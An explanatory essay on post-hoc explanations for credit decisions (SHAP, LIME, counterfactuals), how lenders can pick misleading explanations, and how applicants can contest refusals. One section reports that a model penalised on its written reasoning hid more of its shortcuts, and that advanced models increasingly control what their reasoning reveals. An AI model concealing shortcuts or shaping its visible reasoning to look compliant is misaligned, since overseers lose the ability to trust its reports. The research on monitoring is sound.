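where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest come from a reference group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the features in S come before i and all the others come after it.

For a weighted sum like the lender's, the order makes no difference. Each share is the feature's weight multiplied by the gap between Ana's figure and the group's average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40,000 euros, 0.25 missed payments and debts of 30%, which gives a z of 0.7. Ana's shares are then:

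- Income: 0.05 × (32 − 40) = −0.4
- Missed payment: −0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.6
- Debt: −0.03 × (40 − 30) = −0.3

They account for the whole difference, since 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.6. The missed payment comes out as the main reason.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three desirable properties at once: the features' shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof applies only after someone has chosen v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features. That includes choosing the reference group and the output to explain, so SHAP's answer depends on those choices.

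### How the main reason changes

If the lender compares Ana with approved applicants, who average 50,000 euros, 0.1 missed payments and debts of 28%, her income becomes the main reason for the refusal. The table adds three more comparisons the lender could make with the same model and decision.

| What SHAP explains | Ana compared with | Income | Missed payment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her z | Average applicants | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
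| Her z | Approved applicants | −0.9 | −0.72 | −0.36 |
| Her z | Approved applicants with one missed payment (48,000 euros; debts of 30%) | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| The refusal | One applicant with the average figures | A third | A third | A third |
| The refusal | One applicant with the approved group's average figures | Half | Half | None |

The last two rows show how often each feature changes an approval to a refusal when the lender switches the features one by one. Starting from the average applicant, the decision always becomes a refusal when the second feature is switched to Ana's figure, and each feature is switched second in two of the six orders.

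None of these rows contains a mistake. Depending on which row it used, the lender could tell Ana that her main problem was the missed payment, that it was her income, or that no single feature stood out. With the third row, it could even leave the missed payment off the list, although she would have got the loan if she had made that payment.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records with a more realistic model. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of his available credit. His delinquency was the largest factor when he was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but his credit use was the largest when he was compared with people who had narrowly passed despite similar payment histories. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that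 the comparison isn't necessarily appropriate just because the factors' shares add up correctly.

The choice of comparison group doesn't always matter this much. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compared an applicant with all applicants, with those who had repaid, and with those who had defaulted. The explanations from the first two comparisons were fairly similar, because most people in the data had repaid.

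*The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes treating the reference group as part of the question and letting the person who receives the explanation choose it. Ana could then ask why she did worse than other people with one missed payment, and the third row would be the right answer. That row is misleading only if the lender doesn't mention the comparison.

### Testing explanations for faithfulness

Researchers have tried to settle such disagreements by measuring faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which to use. An explanation usually can't be checked against a correct answer, because that would require already knowing the model's internal reasoning.

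The measures can also contradict each other. One common test removes the features that an explanation names and checks whether the output changes. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays the same. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

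They argue that neither test is simply wrong, because an explanation can be read in more than one way. The statement that Ana was refused because of her missed payment is true if it means that she would otherwise have got the loan. But it is false if it means that the missed payment was enough on its own, since someone with one missed payment and otherwise average figures would have a z of 0.1 and get the loan.

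A faithful explanation can also be useless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that a tautology is perfectly faithful. For example, the lender could tell Ana that it refused her because her z was not above 0.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, created artificial data in which only five or six of 20 features mattered and trained neural networks on it, so that there was a known answer to check explanations against. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method put the features in exactly the right order.

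| Task | SHAP | LIME | SHAP's attribution to irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.64 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Curved relationships | 0.51 | 0.36 | 41% |
| Interacting features | 0.47 | 0.23 | 50% |

These results probably exaggerate how badly both methods perform. The answer key describes the data rather than what the networks learned from it. Because the networks had memorised their training examples, they may have used some of the irrelevant features, and a faithful explanation would then have to name them. Katakam also calculated the answer key in a way that resembles the paper's own new method, which ranked first on most measures. Still, LIME did much worse on complicated tasks than on simple ones, as one would expect from a method that approximates a curve with a straight line.

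### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, base their argument on the fact that one output can have several different explanations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A developer can learn something from each explanation, while a lender can send the applicant whichever one is hardest to contest.

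One argument is that explanations help people to act only if they are true. A complicated model has no unique true reason for its output, so somebody has to choose among plausible explanations. In an adversarial setting, the party that chooses has an interest in hiding problems. An outsider can't show that the choice was wrong, because there is no right answer to compare it with. A lender, for example, could hide a problem this way without lying or tampering with anything.

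Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that give the explainer this freedom:

- **The method.** For one person in a set of American census data, SHAP gave a large share to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to capital gains.
- **Its settings.** LIME's results vary with the size of the neighbourhood, and counterfactuals vary with the distance measure.
- **The model.** Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each.
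- **The reference data.** In a toy example with two groups of people, changing the reference group moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another.

They also found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. Their most worrying result is that, on a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. A reader apparently could not tell from the explanations whether the model had learned anything.

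The argument holds without the strong claim that no true reason exists. The formula with Ana's figures in it is a complete and true account of her refusal, although it doesn't rank the reasons. Every row of the SHAP table is also a true answer to some question. The argument is strongest against a lender that names a "main reason" without saying what it compared her with. The experiments show how far explanations can diverge, but they don't measure how often lenders take advantage of this.

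### Reducing the freedom to choose

#### Fixed comparisons

A regulator could prescribe the method, the output and the reference group before any lender sees the results, so that Ana's lender couldn't pick whichever row of the table it liked. American credit rules partly do this, since they describe two acceptable comparison groups but also allow other methods.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for these refusal notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the choices made in designing the procedure but leaves others open. A regulator who wanted to prescribe the comparison would have to settle the open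 choices by judgement, and the lender would still choose the model.

#### Audits

An auditor could check that the lender followed the prescribed procedure. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a cryptographic way to do this without revealing the model. The lender publicly commits to one set of model weights and explanation settings, then proves for each applicant that it used them. This would stop the lender from making decisions with one model and explaining them with another, but wouldn't show that the settings were sensible.

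Explanations are much harder to check from outside. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors or groups of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for inconsistencies. With many features, they may need an impractically large number of cases to rule out made-up explanations.

Bordt and colleagues add that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly for problems such as discrimination. This is good advice for the auditor, but Ana wouldn't learn from such tests why the lender refused her.

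#### Interpretable models

The lender could also use a model that people can understand directly. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) interpret American credit law as already ruling out any model if nobody can isolate the primary factors behind its decisions. They fear that explanation duties elsewhere will become a formality.

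Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research on this in adversarial settings. Ana's case suggests they are partly right. Her lender's formula is as interpretable as a model can be, and the lender could still choose which reason to call the main one. But if it published the formula, Ana could work out the rest of the table herself and notice what the lender had left out, which she couldn't do with a neural network. An interpretable model may be less accurate, but using one for loans is reasonable if the difference is small.

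### Scoring methods against the AI Act

A lender that keeps its complex model has to pick an explanation method, and Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which methods best suit the AI Act. A legal expert among them grouped the Act's explanation duties, and the team translated each group into properties an explanation should have. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, these are faithfulness, robustness and brevity. They read the provider's duties under Articles 11 and 13, but not Article 86, as requiring the model's complete rationale.

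Researchers started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and selected the ten methods that at least ten surveys cited. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven detailed properties, such as whether it names only features that influenced the output. A method also had to suit the legal duty it would help meet. For instance, LIME explains individual outputs after the system produces them, so the researchers excluded it for the general documentation that Article 11 requires in advance.

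To get a compliance score, they divided the marks by 5 and averaged them within each category, then averaged the categories. Mandatory properties count fully, preferable ones count for 0.75 and partly required ones for 0.5. For SHAP under Article 86, this gives

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8.

Sovrano and colleagues report the first two rows below among their top results, and the other two follow from their marks and formula. Anchors looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same output, and DiCE produces several different counterfactuals.

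| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the provider's instructions and human oversight (0.84) and for the technical documentation (0.76).

SHAP's lead under Article 86 depends a lot on its stability score. Sovrano and colleagues gave it 4 out of 5 because its attributions usually stay the same for a fixed model and input. In Ana's case, the model and input were fixed, but the main reason still changed with the reference group. If they had given SHAP a 1 for stability, as they did DiCE and Anchors, its Article 86 score would have dropped to 0.67 and it would have lost its lead.

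The ranking held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the expert marks, which are less certain. ChatGPT drafted those marks, and the researchers revised every one against the literature. They warn that the scores only compare these ten methods and don't prove compliance. A lender can use the scores to draw up a shortlist, but shouldn't cite SHAP's 0.8 as evidence that its letter to Ana is true.

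### What language models write about their own reasoning

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not match what produces the output. If Ana's lender used such a model to assess applications, it would get a fluent but possibly inaccurate account of each refusal at no extra cost.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved.

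The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. But according to the institute, other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

A lender could check a model's written account of its decision the way it would check a counterfactual. If the model wrote that it refused Ana because of her missed payment, the lender could delete the missed payment from her application and rerun it several times, since the answers may vary. If the model kept refusing her, the missed payment wasn't decisive, however convincing the written reasoning was.

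## Which information lets a person challenge a decision?

Regulators often justify both transparency and explainability by saying that they let people challenge decisions, but a true and clear explanation can still give a person no grounds for a challenge. Suppose a lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment. She knows why it refused her, but she has no reason yet to think the refusal was a mistake.

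### Recourse and contestation

Ana can accept the refusal and ask what to change before she applies again, which is recourse. Or she can argue that the refusal was wrong and the lender should reverse it, which is contestation.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have studied recourse in detail but neglected contestation. One reason is that lenders have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions. Freiesleben et al. think a more basic reason is that nobody had defined contestation precisely enough to work on it.

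Their definition depends on what makes a refusal wrong. In one sense, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. But the lender can't know this in advance, so it refuses anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is below a threshold, here 50%. In a second sense, a refusal is wrong only if the applicant's true figures put her above that threshold. Suppose 100 people with Ana's figures apply and 35 of them would repay, in line with the model's prediction of 35%. The lender refuses all 100, and 35 of those refusals are wrong in the first sense but none in the second.

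Freiesleben and colleagues call these normative and epistemic contestability, and add two weaker levels:

| Level | What Ana would have to show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Evidence the model ignored, which comes closest |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true figures merit approval at the lender's own threshold | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
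| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | Counterfactuals or Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misjudges the chance of repayment for someone similar | LIME |

Only the top two levels concern the lender's decision to refuse Ana in particular. Both hold the lender to its own aims. This is sensible because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own rules.

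### Why explanations rarely prove a mistake

People often suspect a model when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit data, using a decision tree that was right 68% of the time. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved 1,382, and it is hard to see why asking for more money should help. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight for this applicant.

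The applicant could reasonably argue that two such similar requests deserve the same answer, so the decision tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake might be the approval.

For example, suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, but the lender's model doubles every score below 0.5. An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. Another with a score of 0.26 gets an estimate of 52% and receives the loan. The first applicant can point to someone almost identical who got the loan, but his own refusal was correct.

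Above 0.5, the same model's estimate is 2 − 2x for a score of x, so it falls as the score rises. For an applicant with a score of 0.6, LIME would accurately show that a higher score counts against her, which is absurd. Yet the model estimates an 80% chance that she will repay and approves her, and it also makes the right decision about everyone whose score is within 0.1 of hers.

Anchors has a similar limit. Its if-then rule might conflict with an applicant's belief that good savings are enough to merit a loan. If she is right, the model is wrong about someone to whom both rules apply, but that person may not be her. (If her belief is right and does cover her own case, it already proves that she should have got the loan, and she doesn't need Anchors.)

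In all these cases the applicant's intuition was correct, but she still couldn't show that her own refusal was wrong. Intuitions are also often incorrect. For example, a lender can have good legal reasons to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, however similar they are otherwise. Since most models make some errors, proving that one occurred in a similar case is a weak reason to reverse a decision.

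### Three kinds of stronger evidence

#### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. The lender could make these choices differently and get many models that perform about as well as its own but disagree about individual applicants. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set.

Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 of them approve Ana. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the chance of error as

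min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(30/100, 70/100) = 0.30.

If Ana should get the loan, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 30 are wrong, so at least 30% are wrong either way.

The formula assumes that Ana's recorded figures are correct, that the lender's model and the other 100 are random draws from the same selection process, and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the rest. With a limited number of models, the estimate tends to be slightly too low.

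Freiesleben and colleagues count this disagreement among the kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, but it seems better suited to getting a review. The 0.30 is the chance that a model chosen this way is wrong about Ana, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and the lender used one of the other 70. The lender could also point out that most of the models agree with its decision. If all 100 models refused her, the bound would be zero, although they could all share the same mistake.

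#### Wrong data

Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. With the correct record, Ana's z is 0.2, so her estimated chance of repaying rises from about 0.35 to about 0.55, and the lender should approve her.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an error like this makes a decision epistemically contestable if the model itself is correct. That is a strong assumption, but the lender can hardly reject it after relying on the model to refuse the applicant.

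The decisive fact was in the lender's file before the lender ran the model. The lender could have sent it to Ana to check, so sharing it counts as transparency under the working definition.

An explanation could also have led her to the mistake, but only if it mentioned the missed payment. If the letter had been based on a SHAP comparison with approved applicants who had also missed a payment, it would have named only her income and debts, both of which were correct.

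Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach the same conclusion using the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but she might receive one about something else. They recommend that the bank simply confirm its records with her, correct any errors and run the application again.

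Explanations are more useful when the file is long. If the lender held 600 items on Ana, she could use a counterfactual to choose which one to check first. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people test a limited number of changed inputs on the model. Ana could then find out whether a disputed item matters before spending weeks proving it wrong.

#### Evidence the model ignored

The lender's model has no feature for savings, so its output can't reflect the 15,000 euros Ana has in the bank. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with the case of a student who answers a school's accusation of cheating by producing her drafts and the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the school knew, but the school should still consider the new evidence.

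They offer a proof that additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, meaning refusals of people who would repay and approvals of people who wouldn't. The proof assumes the best possible model for each set of features. It works only when the lender's threshold is a 50% chance of repayment, although they state the result for any threshold. Suppose a stricter lender requires a chance of repayment above 90% and approves 100 people who each have a 91% chance, of whom about nine default. New evidence splits them into 50 people at 97% and 50 at 85%. The lender now refuses the second group, most of whom would have repaid, and makes about 44 wrong decisions instead of nine.

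Ana's lender does use 50%, so its decisions should improve on average. In practice she would have to persuade a person, because the lender has no model that includes savings and so can't recalculate. She would also need to know that the model leaves out savings, which the lender could show her by listing the model's features in its notice.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections such as discrimination, where counterfactuals are strongest. Huang and Grote argue that someone could demand a review based on a single statement, such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". It doesn't matter whether race was the main reason, or whether a smaller change would also have got the person an interview.

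Huang and Grote also set a lower standard of proof, requiring only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual about race can justify a review even though it doesn't prove that the applicant was the best candidate, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

Sometimes a person needs more than a counterfactual to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, lost out on low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. To build such a case, he would need to know that better test results would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness had caused the results and that it was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the claim that it was irrelevant, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

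A counterfactual can also help someone find relevant evidence that a model did not use. Huang and Grote describe a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have classed him this way if he ate meat. The model has presumably picked up a link between vegan diets and a lack of iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Without the explanation, he might not have realised that his thalassemia was relevant. He would still need to know a fair amount about nutrition to make the argument.

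A single counterfactual can't both advise a person on getting a better decision and support a discrimination claim, because the advice concerns things she can change, such as debts, while the claim usually concerns things she can't, such as her age or race. The lender has an interest in choosing the counterfactual that wouldn't support a claim. Testing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white when changing either her race or her sex alone would make no difference but changing both would. Testing every combination of ten such features would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 tests.

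Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants choose and submit several queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. The number of queries would have to be limited, because people could use the answers to copy the model or infer private information. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, although the two papers start from different views of what counterfactuals can prove.

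The Court of Justice also held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people need to know the reasons for an automated decision in order to contest it effectively. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR's right to an explanation should arguably include query access and information about disagreement between models, which goes well beyond what the Court required. They also propose that applicants should be able to submit new evidence, which fits the GDPR's existing right to express one's point of view.

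### Explanation or justification?

Górski argues that even a good technical explanation is the wrong thing to give a borrower. He uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them, not to describe their brain activity during the trial.

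A judge who relies on an expert witness can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to justify its decision with more than the score. A list of weights is accurate only in a technical sense, and he calls the borrower's right to an explanation a "regulatory fiction" if she can't use the list to protect her interests.

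For Ana, a technical explanation might be that the missed payment contributed −0.6 and her debts −0.3. A justification might be:

> We lend only to people who are likely to repay. Your file shows one missed payment. In our experience, missed payments are linked to later defaults. Together with your debts, this makes the risk too high for this loan.

She could challenge almost every part of this, but she couldn't do much with −0.6. She could deny that she missed the payment, ask for evidence that one missed payment matters, or argue that the law doesn't allow the lender to consider some of the information.

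The lender could write a persuasive justification using reasons that played no part in the refusal. Judges also give reasons afterwards, but a higher court can test whether those reasons support the ruling. If Ana's lender cited only her debts, she might never discover the false record. A justification should therefore include the factors that changed the outcome, which someone must first find with a technical explanation. Górski's proposal works better as an addition to technical explanations than as a replacement.

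In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process, respect for human agency, and greater authority for the decision-maker. Having to write down reasons improves decisions because it tends to make officials think more carefully, but it doesn't have this effect on a model. They conclude that explanations of AI outputs largely fail at the first three purposes and do very well at the fourth. Such explanations could make people accept decisions they ought to challenge.

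This objection also applies to Górski's plans for automation. He is working on using language models to write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. The letters might be much easier to read, but Ana's could be written without a loan officer thinking about her case.

Ana thus needs different information depending on what she thinks went wrong:

| Ground for the challenge | What Ana needs | Working sense |
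|---|---|---|
| The lender's data is wrong | The figures it used | Transparency |
| The model ignored something important | A list of its features | Transparency |
| Equally good models disagree | The share that would approve her | Transparency, once the lender has trained them |
| The model used a forbidden characteristic | Whether changing it would change the decision | Explainability |
| The lender's reasons are bad ones | The reasons it actually applied | Explainability |

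### How people use explanations

#### Legal experts

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR and AI to assess explanations of two loan refusals, one correct and one mistaken. They contacted about thirty experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. Each expert took the role of a bank's legal adviser. Their opinions of the explanations were nearly the same for both refusals.

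Most participants found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. Most also thought a SHAP chart of the whole model was unsuitable for contesting a decision, while participants were evenly split on SHAP charts of the individual refusal. DiCE's counterfactuals did best, as a small majority considered them suitable for contesting the refusal, but not for checking whether it was lawful and fair.

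One expert liked that customers could use DiCE to verify "that their data are entered correctly". But the researchers had displayed the customer's data beside the counterfactuals, so this benefit may have come from disclosing the data and not from the explanation. Only six experts judged DiCE, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of which method is best.

#### People making decisions with AI

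Other studies put participants in the decision-maker's position, so they are more relevant to a loan officer reviewing Ana's file than to Ana herself.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people each decide eight loan applications. Participants had no AI, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with one of four kinds of explanation. Participants were no more accurate with feature-based explanations than in the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations raised overall accuracy, although participants found them less understandable.

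Counterfactuals helped particularly when the AI was right, because they led participants to rely on it more. This helps a bank make better decisions, but it is weak evidence that counterfactuals help anyone notice when the AI is wrong. Participants also relied on the AI more when its reported confidence was high.

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports data showing that participants did not always read the explanations in detail, as the researchers had assumed they would.

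#### Spotting bias

Information about a model's bias seems more likely to help a person challenge a decision. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, describes an earlier experiment in which more participants recognised that an algorithm was biased after getting a simple explanation of it.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information changes decisions. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to decide parole cases in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. They gave prisoners of different sexes and ethnicities the same criminal histories, so any difference in treatment would come from the participants.

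Participants who saw the charts showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But recommendations with charts were only marginally better than those without. Daish and colleagues had balanced the recommendations to be fair, which may explain much of the improvement. They had also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment shows how people respond to a warning about bias, not whether they can detect bias themselves. The charts presented a model as more or less biased without giving reasons for a recommendation, so under the working definitions they are closer to transparency than to explainability.

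#### Professional reviewers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a much larger study, an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair, and followed the advice in about 55% of cases whichever AI gave it. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

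The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Ana has a right to ask for a human review, but if she only asks the loan officer to look again, the officer may well agree with the model. She has a much better chance if she sends proof that the missed payment isn't hers, because the officer can check that without judging the model.
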